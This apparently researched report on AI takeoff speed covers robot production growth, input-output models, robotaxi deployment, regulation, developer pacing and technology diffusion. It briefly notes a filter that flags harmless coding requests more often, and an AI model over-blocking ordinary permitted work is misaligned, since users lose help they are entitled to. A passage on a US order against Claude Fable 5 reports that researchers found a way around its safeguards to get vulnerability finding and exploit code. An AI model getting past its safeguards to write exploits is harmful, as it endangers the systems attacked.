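Manufacturers usually get better at making something as they make more of it. If robots become twice as easy to build, the same factories can produce twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar found no reliable data for robots, so they looked at how many times output had to double in other fields before costs halved. It took 1 to 2.5 doublings in hardware industries, 2 to 10 in energy, and about 3 in the economy as a whole. They expect robots to need between 1 and 5.

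Suppose the number of robots takes a year to double at first, and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the three after that take nine months. However many doublings follow, the total stays under six years. If the growth rate instead doubles after every doubling in the number of robots, the limit is two years, and if it doubles after every five, the limit is ten. The number of robots can't become infinite, so something must break the pattern before then. The constraint could be energy, materials or, as Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge, one kind of equipment that improves more slowly than the rest and limits production.

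### Nanotechnology

Robots of ordinary size would eventually reach a limit on how fast large objects can be built. Small things can reproduce faster, partly because they have more surface area for their weight and so can absorb materials faster. Davidson and Hadshar therefore suppose that machines would shrink, eventually to microscopic devices that can build almost anything.

The note estimates how fast robot populations could grow from how fast organisms reproduce. Some bacteria double in hours, but they may be too simple to develop into complex industry. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double their population in days, and rats take about six weeks. The note concludes that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks.

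Energy would limit the number of robots. The human body runs on about 100 watts, and 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion robots of the same efficiency. That is a billion times the roughly 100,000 humanoid robots ever made when Davidson and Hadshar wrote, which would be enough growth for the learning curves to reach biological speeds.

Flies and rats show that complex things can reproduce this fast, but they grow from food that other organisms have made. A machine economy would also have to mine, refine and transport its materials. Nobody has built anything close to a general-purpose microscopic factory, so this stage is much more speculative than the others.

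### An estimate from input-output tables

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, makes a more detailed calculation that accounts for the suppliers the factory method leaves out. It uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017, and companion tables that list each industry's equipment and buildings. Binder had suggested the factory method to Davidson and Hadshar, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

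The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s, and the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand. For every good, production has to cover three uses:

output = amount used up in production + replacement of worn-out equipment + *g* × existing stock

Here *g* is the growth rate, and the task is to find the highest *g* that all industries can sustain together. In a simplified version with only one good, an economy has equipment worth 100 and produces 130 a year. It uses up 50 as materials and needs 10 for repairs, which leaves 70 for new equipment. The stock of equipment then grows by 70% a year and doubles in about one year. If people consumed 60 of that 70, growth would fall to 10% and doubling would take seven years.

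Today's economy is closer to the slower case. People consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and extra factories would be of little use without workers to staff them. Binder finds that once robots can do the work, output could double roughly every year. Robots and chips are such a small part of the total that making them ten times as expensive hardly changes the result. With construction delays, output would still double in well under two years. The doubling time would be 20 months if people consumed half of the output, and close to two years if the economy gave up fossil fuels.

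The estimate is conservative because Binder assumes no new technology, no savings from larger production runs, and the methods of 2017, which firms had designed around human workers. The tables do leave out the rising cost of mining poorer ores, but mining is only about 1% of output. Leontief used his tables in 1945 to predict American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. That result supports the method, but a fully automated economy would differ from today's far more than the economy of 1950 differed from that of 1945.

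The one-year figure is also for an already automated economy. In a separate 71-sector model of the transition, Binder found that total output would take several years to double. Investors would have to compete for machine tools and construction workers, so prices of physical goods would rise at first. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

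Binder also argues that a few tasks only people can do would not matter much. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, which Binder thinks is long enough to automate the remaining tasks. He calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" beside the uncertainty about when such AI will arrive. That is reasonable for a forecast of the arrival date, but a few extra years could double the length of a three-year takeoff.

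The calculation depends most on its premise that AI able to do all remote work could also control robots. Binder reasons that some remote work already requires spatial judgement and real-time control. He adds that hardware has been good enough for decades. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and amputees do farm work with simple split hooks. Today's systems do not yet meet the premise, but Davidson's 100%-AI would by definition, since its cognitive tasks include the looking and deciding in a plumber's job.

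### Robots at work in 2026

Factories worldwide had a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). That was 9% more than a year earlier and more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 robots in 2025, 59% of them in China. The federation forecasts that annual installations will grow about 7% a year, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029. South Korea, the most automated country, has more than nine manufacturing employees for every robot.

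Shipments of humanoid robots are growing much faster, from a very small base. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that the firm counted more than 38,000 in the first nine months. These counts are rough. For the first half of the year, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites one estimate of 19,100 worldwide and another of over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone.

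Most of these robots do little ordinary work. Counterpoint Research found that more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and producing training data, 19% to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing, and 5% to warehouses and logistics. By those figures, factories and warehouses received only about 4,000 robots. IDC (2026) reported that over 85% of the previous year's shipments went to performances, education, data collection and guided tours.

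Price is no longer the main obstacle. Binder notes that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. A $30,000 robot that replaced $30-an-hour labour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. Few firms have bought robots for ordinary work, which suggests that the robots can't yet do enough of it reliably. Production also takes time to organise. AgiBot, the largest maker, had built 20,000 humanoids by September. In Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), the company describes prototypes, mass production, supply chains and maintenance as separate challenges.

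### How many doublings until robots match human workers?

The time needed to build up a robot workforce depends on the doubling time and the number of doublings required from the current stock. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) reports 152 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees worldwide, or one for every 66 people. Reaching one robot per manufacturing employee would take six doublings. Matching all manual labour would take 8.6 doublings from a stock of 5 million robots, assuming for illustration that there are 2 billion manual workers and that each robot does the work of one person.

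However, most industrial robots repeat one programmed motion, so counting each as a worker overstates what they can do. A stricter count would start with the roughly 60,000 recent humanoids that manufacturers have shipped. If the doubling time stays constant, the number of years is the number of doublings multiplied by the doubling time. The last column instead assumes that the doubling time halves after every three doublings.

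| Goal and starting stock | Doublings | Years at 6 months each | Years at 1 year each | Years at 2 years each | Years at 1 year, then shortening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One robot per factory worker, from today's industrial robots | 6.0 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 4.5 |
| 2 billion robots, from 5 million industrial robots | 8.6 | 4.3 | 8.6 | 17 | 5.2 |
| 2 billion robots, from 60,000 humanoids | 15 | 7.5 | 15 | 30 | 5.8 |

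The time robots would take to match human manual labour depends far more on how quickly their stock doubles than on the number of workers. Twice as many workers would add one doubling, while robots that each worked three shifts would need about one and a half fewer. At the 2025 growth rate of 9%, the stock doubles every eight years, so matching manual labour from a start of 5 million robots would take about 70 years.

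If each doubling of production takes less time than the last, the starting stock matters much less. Beginning with humanoids alone then adds only about seven months, because the additional doublings come at the end, when each takes about three weeks. Factories now take a year or two to build, so doublings that fast are hard to believe without technology that does not exist yet.

Davidson's median estimate is that capability takeoff lasts three years. If the number of robots doubled every year, 5 million would become 40 million in that time, or 2% of the assumed manual workforce. AI-directed human labour could raise output sooner, but robots would probably still be scarce when AI could first do all cognitive work.

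### Training data for robots

More robots increase output only if they can do the work, and little of the data they need to learn it exists. Text and video of what people do are plentiful, but they don't record how hard a hand gripped or how a cable resisted. Companies collect such data by recording people operating robots by remote control, then train models to imitate the movements. Binder writes that systems trained this way can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

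The clearest sign of the data shortage is that companies buy humanoids to produce training data. Counterpoint Research reports that one maker's robots work in several data production centres, and that unmanned pharmacies and other shops have become important training grounds. Developers are also adding world models, which predict the results of an action, to the models that turn images and instructions into movement. Counterpoint Research expects this to help robots handle new tasks from few examples, but its forecast is not evidence that they already can.

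A company could collect most of this data quickly, unlike the results of a five-year drug trial. If 10,000 operators each recorded 2,000 hours a year at $20 an hour, the company would have 20 million hours of practice after one year for $400 million in wages. It is unknown how much robots' skills would improve as a result. Language models improved with far more data, but text was almost free, and warehouses and kitchens differ from one another in ways that recordings may not capture.

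Robots can gain new skills faster than factories can build more robots. Once a developer has taught one robot to wire a junction box, the developer can send the same software to every robot with similar hands. A shortage of training data could therefore hold robots back for years and then ease quickly, leaving the number of robots as the main limit.

### Robotaxis

Self-driving taxis show how a working physical capability spreads. Alphabet's Waymo already drives more safely than people by most measures. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, in which Waymo's cars crashed 1.28 times per million miles and human drivers crashed 4.06 times. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception, so the result may not hold everywhere.

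Waymo's own figures are more favourable. The company claims 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026) over 271 million driverless miles (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026). That distance is too short to compare deaths, because at the American rate of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, ordinary traffic would have had only about three over the same distance.

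Despite this record, the fleet is small. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, puts it at about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026. The September estimates below are Bloomberg's, as reported by Herger (2026) in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*.

| Metropolitan area | Vehicles | Service area (km²) |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | over 1,200 | over 860 |
| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 310 |
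| Phoenix | over 500 | over 900 |
| Austin | over 300 | over 390 |
| Miami | over 200 | 260 |
| Dallas | 100 | 130 |
| Houston | over 50 | 130 |

The main constraint on driverless cars has varied by place. In Phoenix it was the technology, because Arizona had few rules for them. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009, but Waymo didn't open driverless rides to the public in Phoenix until October 2020.

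In San Francisco, Waymo's software was ready before the company had all the permits it needed. California requires one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to operate without a driver and another from the Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. Waymo was giving its own employees driverless rides in the city by March 2022, but the commission didn't let it sell driverless rides to the public at all hours until August 2023. Waymo then kept a waiting list until June 2024. New York was stricter, and the permit it gave Waymo in August 2025 allowed only tests with a specialist behind the wheel.

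A company can also lose its permits. In October 2023, California suspended the permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise halted driverless service nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding it the following year.

By 2026, the supply of vehicles had become a more important limit. Waymo served 15 US metropolitan areas by October and was preparing to enter about a dozen more cities, but it needed cars to do so (Herger 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). Tens of thousands of people had signed up when it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, and it let them in gradually (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Denver had only dozens of cars, so supply is a likely reason, although outsiders could not easily distinguish a shortage from caution in a new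 city. Waymo can extend service quickly where it already operates. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert 2026) describes an expansion across five areas within a week.

Better software can increase the use of each car only up to a limit. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports over half a million paid rides a week, or about 18 per vehicle per day. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of the miles driven in California carry no passenger. Perfect dispatching could therefore at most about double the passenger miles from the same amount of driving. Beyond that, Waymo needs more cars, along with depots, chargers, cleaners and remote staff to help vehicles that get stuck.

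Waymo plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, partly funded by $5 billion of new debt. Going from 4,000 to 20,000 in 14 months would mean doubling about every six months, twice as fast as Davidson and Hadshar's estimate for self-reproducing factories. Growth this fast is possible because Hyundai and Geely already make cars by the million and can divert a small share to robotaxis. Early makers of general-purpose robots could also use existing factories, until their orders exceeded what those factories could produce.

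## Regulation, licensing and political resistance

Like Waymo's robotaxis, many uses of AI need permission from a regulator, a professional body or a union.

Rules on AI can slow takeoff at two points. Development rules limit how companies build AI systems, for example by capping the size of training runs, so they delay the arrival of capable AI. Use rules limit how hospitals, law firms, ports and other organizations may use existing systems, so they slow the spread of AI. A country with strict use rules and loose development rules could have very capable AI for years before most of its economy changed.

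### How use rules slow adoption

In some fields, a company must prove that a product works before selling it. IDx-DR is an AI system that checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. Its developer, founded in 2010, tested it on 900 patients at ten clinics. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration made it the first AI system allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the images. Even after approval, Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, had no national payment rate for such tests until January 2022.

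Professional licensing can keep AI out of a field altogether. Most US states forbid practising law without a licence. Joshua Browder, the head of the company DoNotPay, planned to have an AI send arguments through an earpiece to a defendant in traffic court in February 2023. He cancelled it in January, saying that state bar officials had warned him he could go to jail. The Federal Trade Commission later accused DoNotPay of advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work matched a human lawyer's, and in September 2024 the company agreed to pay $193,000. Licensing may therefore have protected the defendant from a poor product, though it would have blocked a good one too. Kapoor and colleagues count bans on AI legal advice and resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers as cases where defending the status quo blocks progress.

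Liability can discourage the use of AI even where it is legal. Suppose an AI system saves a clinic $40 per scan but misses a cancer in one scan out of 20,000, and each miss costs the clinic $1 million in damages. Expected damages are $50 per scan, so the clinic loses money by using the system. A radiologist who missed twice as many cancers could still cost the clinic less if the radiologist's insurer paid the damages. Courts also tend to judge doctors by accepted professional practice, which makes it risky to follow an unusual AI recommendation until other doctors do the same. A manufacturer can remove much of this obstacle by accepting liability, as the maker of IDx-DR did.

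Other laws require a person to make the final decision. In August 2025, Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy, although licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work. Since 2018, EU data protection law has given people a qualified right to refuse important decisions that software makes alone. How much such laws slow work down depends on how long the human step takes. If an official used to spend an hour on each application and now spends six minutes checking the AI's work, each official can handle at most ten times as many applications, however fast the AI becomes. Approving applications without reading them would remove this limit, but it would also remove the protection that human review is meant to provide.

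Unions can negotiate similar limits into contracts. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024, partly over automation. In February 2025 their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, ratified a contract that bars fully automated port equipment. Organized workers can therefore block a technology that already works elsewhere, but this contract covers only one industry and expires in September 2030.

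Governments are also large customers, and their purchases account for roughly an eighth of GDP in rich countries. They have to follow rules on tenders, budgets and security that private firms can ignore. A US federal agency, for example, generally needs a security authorization before it can use a commercial cloud service.

A delay of constant length postpones AI's impact without lengthening impact takeoff. If regulators review every medical AI system for two years, hospitals receive each one two years late, but improvements still arrive as fast as developers make them. Takeoff lengthens if the delays grow. An agency that can review 100 products a year but receives 300 applications adds two years of work to its backlog every year. A rule that permanently reserves a task for people has a stronger effect, because that task can become a weak link that limits overall output.

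### Dourado's argument about the largest sectors

The economist Eli Dourado argued in early 2023 that rules, more than a lack of technology, hold back housing, energy, transport and health care. He expected AI to do little for economic growth unless politicians changed those rules. He compared AI with computers, which the economist Robert Solow said in 1987 were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Dourado saw the same pattern in the internet and the smartphone, apart from faster growth from 1995 to 2005.

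He attributes most housing problems to restrictions on how owners may use land. He had once expected the internet to break the estate agents' cartel, but the cartel survived. In energy and transport, he thinks AI could improve operations, but permits and other non-technical obstacles would still limit what companies can build. In medicine, he points to the cost of clinical trials, which by one estimate rose from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, and blames most of the increase on dysfunction in the industry. He expected AI to transform media production, but media make up only about 2% of the world economy.

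Suppose the four sectors account for 40% of spending, and rules keep their output fixed while AI makes all other output unlimited. Under the weak-link formula, total output would then rise to about 1.5 times its current level if the elasticity of substitution is 0.3, and 2.5 times if it is 0.5.

The rules allow AI to do a good deal of work in regulated industries. It can handle a hospital's billing, a builder's scheduling or a power company's maintenance planning, because no licence reserves these tasks for people. AI could also lower the cost of compliance by drafting environmental reviews and permit applications, though a project's opponents could use it to draft objections just as cheaply. Dourado's argument is most persuasive where someone can veto a project. For example, a town council that doesn't want apartment blocks will reject them even if AI improves the drawings.

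His argument is about economic impact rather than technical capability, a distinction he illustrates with a story from his teens. After watching a jerky clip over dial-up, he decided that online video would never work. He was wrong about the technology, but he thinks he would have been right to predict that it would add little to growth. Systems that can do all cognitive work would be a much bigger change than online video, but his four sectors still give good reason to expect impact to lag behind capability.

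### Where the law stands

The main AI laws in the United States and the European Union differ in which kind of rule they emphasise.

| Law | Kind of rule | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Development | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | Development | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
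| Illinois SB 315 | Development | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | Use | 2 December 2027 | Manage risks, keep records, provide human oversight |
| EU AI Act, AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Use | 2 August 2028 | The same duties, as part of product approval |

The state laws described in The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* mostly require large developers to disclose what they do, and they probably delay the arrival of capable AI very little. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the states have led on AI regulation while politicians in Washington argue over whether federal law should override state laws.

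The EU's duties could slow adoption more, but legislators postponed them before they applied. The amendment took effect in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It gave employers and banks 16 months beyond the original date of August 2026, and manufacturers a year beyond August 2027.

Public opinion favours more restriction. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said that AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll in September found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In all five surveys that Our World in Data compared, more Americans were negative than positive about AI. In a 32-country Ipsos survey, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited, and those in Europe and North America were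 more nervous.

These polls show support for slowing AI development more clearly than for limiting its use. Someone who thinks AI companies are moving too fast may still want AI to provide a quicker diagnosis or a cheaper will. The groups that oppose its use tend to be smaller and have more at stake, such as the dockworkers, and they can win concessions without majority support.

### Slowdowns by AI developers in autumn 2026

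Companies can also restrict themselves. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model fell short in alignment tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so its customers waited at most a month and a half.

In September, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had paused model launches and delayed its next model's pretraining, the first large stage of training, by at least six weeks. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, and Amodei proposed a law requiring all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days.

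The pause on launches limits use, because customers wait while Anthropic's own research continues. The other two measures limit development, but how much they limit it depends on what researchers can do in the meantime. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project's model that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Research and development continues during the delay, so Anthropic loses much less than six weeks of progress.

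Waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to every new model. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait throughout takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A 60-to-90-day wait would delay them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

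All these estimates come from one family of models, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high. If they are roughly right, the strictest of these proposals would add four or five months to a three-year takeoff, less than the year or two Amodei hopes to gain.

Regulators could also set a speed limit on deployment. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that may prove harmful and that nobody can withdraw once it has spread. In the model, society learns about the danger both by using the technology more widely and by waiting. The paper shows that a regulator who knows less than the company and is unsure of its motives gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the company may scale up in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. Below the cap, the company chooses its own pace.

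Koh and Sanguanmoo don't estimate what the cap should be. For illustration, expanding medical AI from 1% of patients to all of them would take a little over four years if regulators let its use triple every year, and almost seven if they let it double. Careful regulators could therefore lengthen impact takeoff by several years even if the technology turned out to be safe.

### How fast a government can halt use

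On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for every customer, as Weyl, Evans and White recount in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (2026).

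Independent reports confirm that the order was issued and later lifted. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, called the order a reversal of US policy. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported on 30 June that the Commerce Department had lifted the restrictions after a review. Access returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

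Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a way around the model's safeguards that Amazon researchers had found. The technique let Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code to exploit one. Anthropic found that much weaker models could produce the same code, and objected that applying such a standard to every company would essentially halt all new releases. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also flags harmless coding requests more often, so some of the restriction remained after the order ended.

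The episode shows that a government can halt the use of an AI system within hours if one company runs the system on servers it controls, but not if people have already downloaded the model. The order left Anthropic's other models available, so most customers could switch to a slightly weaker one. Hardly anyone yet depended on the halted models, which were three days old. Switching off a system that hospitals or banks relied on would be much more disruptive.

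Firms may respond by choosing more carefully which models to build into their operations. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that such an order can cover internal tools and autonomous agents that send requests to a restricted model, as well as foreign employees and contractors who use it indirectly. Weyl and colleagues see the episode as a sign that AI is advancing faster than the institutions that govern it. Officials stopped two models in an afternoon but needed more than two weeks to agree on terms for bringing them back.

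### Could regulation block explosive growth?

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined regulation as one of nine objections to the idea that AI could raise world economic growth above 30% a year. They judged it "unlikely" that rules on training and deployment would prevent this. They gave about even odds that widespread automation followed by explosive growth will occur this century.

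Regulation could slow a takeoff because large training runs need so much computing hardware that governments can find them. Copyright law could also restrict training data, and a visible disaster could frighten governments into acting. To prevent a takeoff, however, the rules would have to last for decades across most of the world, while the economic and military rewards for breaking them would be enormous.

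Better algorithms would also make limits on training compute harder to enforce. Estimates from computer vision have algorithmic efficiency doubling every 9 to 16 months. If a government banned training runs above 1e27 FLOP, then after five years at those rates a developer could match the performance of a run that size with 13 to 100 times less compute. The government would have to keep lowering the limit and monitoring smaller and smaller computing facilities. Rules on how AI is used don't have this problem, because inspectors can find a hospital however little compute its AI took to train.

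Erdil and Besiroglu cite England, which banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. People smuggled out machines, blueprints and expertise anyway from the 1780s to the 1840s, and the government eventually repealed the bans. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect, more than the regulation of nuclear power. That comparison is reasonable for rules on developing AI, but nuclear power may be a closer match for many rules on using it, because a country gains no military advantage from, for example, letting AI decide court cases.

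Their growth model, another weak-link model, shows how much rules on AI use could matter. Its pessimistic setting has an elasticity of substitution of one-third. If AI does unlimited amounts of every task except a fraction *f*, and everyone moves into the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of *f* to the power −1.5. They derived this for tasks that are hard to automate, but it applies equally to tasks that the law reserves for people. Licensing can tighten this limit by keeping displaced workers out of the reserved tasks, which changes the exponent to −0.5.

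| Share of tasks reserved for people | Output if displaced workers can move into them | Annual growth over ten years | Output if licensing keeps them out | Annual growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89 times | 57% | 4.5 times | 16% |
| 10% | 32 times | 41% | 3.2 times | 12% |
| 20% | 11 times | 27% | 2.2 times | 8% |
| 30% | 6 times | 20% | 1.8 times | 6% |

If workers can move freely into the reserved tasks, rules have to reserve about 17% of tasks for humans to keep growth below 30% a year for a decade. If licensing keeps workers out of those tasks, reserving 5% is enough. These estimates leave out new inventions and the possibility that someone finds a way to do without the reserved tasks, so they probably overstate how well such rules would limit growth. But they are also based on unlimited output in all other tasks, which overstates what AI could produce.

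Erdil and Besiroglu also ask whether regulation could keep growth near historical rates for several decades, which is a stricter test than a takeoff forecast requires. A rule that lasted ten years and then collapsed would fail that test, but it could still extend an impact takeoff from three years to more than a decade.

### Does competition erode restrictions?

A common reply is that no country or company can risk holding back while its rivals advance. The 1,386 employees of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July described intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a joint slowdown. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart,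 and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, a US rule that delayed development by more than a year would end the American lead if China kept its pace.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American AI companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. This would make the American lead last somewhat longer, but only while Chinese companies are still following American ones.

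Competition puts much less pressure on rules about AI use in local services. A hospital in Ohio doesn't lose its patients to one in Shenzhen, and nearby hospitals have to follow the same rules. Genetically modified crops show how long such restrictions can last. American farmers grow them on more than 90% of their maize and soybean land, while farmers in the EU have grown almost none for over 25 years. The EU does import modified soybeans as animal feed, so trade weakened the restriction without ending it. AI could offer much larger gains than modified crops, which would create stronger pressure to loosen the rules.

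Firms can create pressure to change regulations by winning customers first. Uber began offering rides in San Francisco in 2010 despite objections from regulators, and in 2013 California created a new legal category for such companies. AI companies can do something similar, because people can ask a general chatbot about a rash or a parking fine at home, whatever the licensing rules for doctors and lawyers. But a chatbot can't sign a prescription or represent someone in court, and professions can protect those powers long after they lose their monopoly on advice.

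## How quickly organizations adopt AI

Most office work needs no licence, but a company that buys a capable AI system can still wait years to benefit much, because it has to fit the system into work designed around people. Economists call the spread of a technology through people, firms and countries "diffusion", and for electricity it took decades.

### What a firm has to change

Suppose an insurer buys AI that can assess a damage claim in a minute, a job that takes an employee half an hour. If customers wait ten days for a decision, mostly because claims sit in queues and documents arrive late, faster assessment hardly shortens the wait. To shorten it much, the insurer also has to redesign the process, for example by letting the AI request missing documents as soon as a claim arrives.

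The AI needs to know what an experienced employee knows. Some of this knowledge is in old databases that new software can't read. Some is unwritten, such as which repair shops inflate their bills. Anthropic's September 2025 Economic Index, a regular study of how people use the company's models, found that businesses supplied much longer background material for complex tasks. It suggested that the effort of gathering scattered information could limit such uses.

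Until an insurer trusts an AI to settle claims, employees have to check its work. If a claim takes 30 minutes by hand, a check takes ten minutes, and one claim in ten has to be redone, each claim still takes an average of 13 minutes of human work, so output per employee a little more than doubles. Cutting the errors to one claim in a hundred saves less than three more minutes. The large gain comes when the insurer lets the AI settle claims unchecked.

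Evidence for that decision takes time to collect. To show that serious mistakes affect fewer than one claim in a thousand, an insurer would have to check about 3,000 claims and find no serious mistakes. At 50 claims a week, that would take more than a year, and switching to a new model would mean repeating part of the test. Large firms can run such tests faster, which may be one reason they use AI more.

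Staff also need training to use AI. In a Census Bureau survey of US firms in the winter of 2023–24, many of the firms using AI had trained employees, developed new workflows or bought cloud services to accommodate it (Bonney et al., 2024, *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*).

### Factory electrification

The economic historian Paul David used factories to explain why a powerful technology can take so long to raise productivity. According to History News Network's summary of his 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, New York and London had generating stations by the early 1880s, but an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient.

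A steam-powered factory ran on one large engine. Shafts and belts carried its power through several floors, and managers placed machines where the shafts could reach them. The first factories to electrify often replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts. Later, owners gave each group of machines its own motor, and eventually each machine had its own. Devine traces this change from 1880 to 1930 in *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). Electrification saved energy, but Devine considers the increase in output from the same labour and capital more important. With a motor on each machine, a factory could occupy a single floor, arrange its machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest.

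Owners had good reasons to wait. Their old factories still made money, architects and engineers had to learn new designs, and electricity from utilities became cheap only gradually. Electricity's share of the power used in American manufacturing rose from 10% in 1900 to 80% in 1930. Productivity growth accelerated in nearly every branch of manufacturing in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations opened. David calculated that the spread of electric motors could account statistically for about half of the acceleration.

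Damron's *Gains from factory electrification* uses records of individual North Carolina manufacturers from 1905 to 1926, because national figures can't show that electricity caused the gains. Manufacturers that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that didn't. Better-run firms may have electrified first, which could explain some of the difference, but the result suggests that early adopters made large gains even though the national trend was slow.

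### Measured lags for other technologies

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated that countries adopted 15 technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the method to 31 technologies and 139 countries and found an average of 41 years.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag before countries adopted it (years) |
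|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Digital technologies have spread much faster than older ones, but solar power and electric cars spread slowly despite being fairly recent. AI should spread more like the internet, because people can use it on devices and networks they already have.

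The shortest lags need some caution because the data end in 2023, so no lag for 4G could exceed 14 years, and the 4G figures count everyone within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. More importantly, the lag measures when a technology arrives in a country and is a poor guide to how thoroughly people then use it. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted only about 53% as intensively as advanced economies do.

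### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the term doesn't mean minor.

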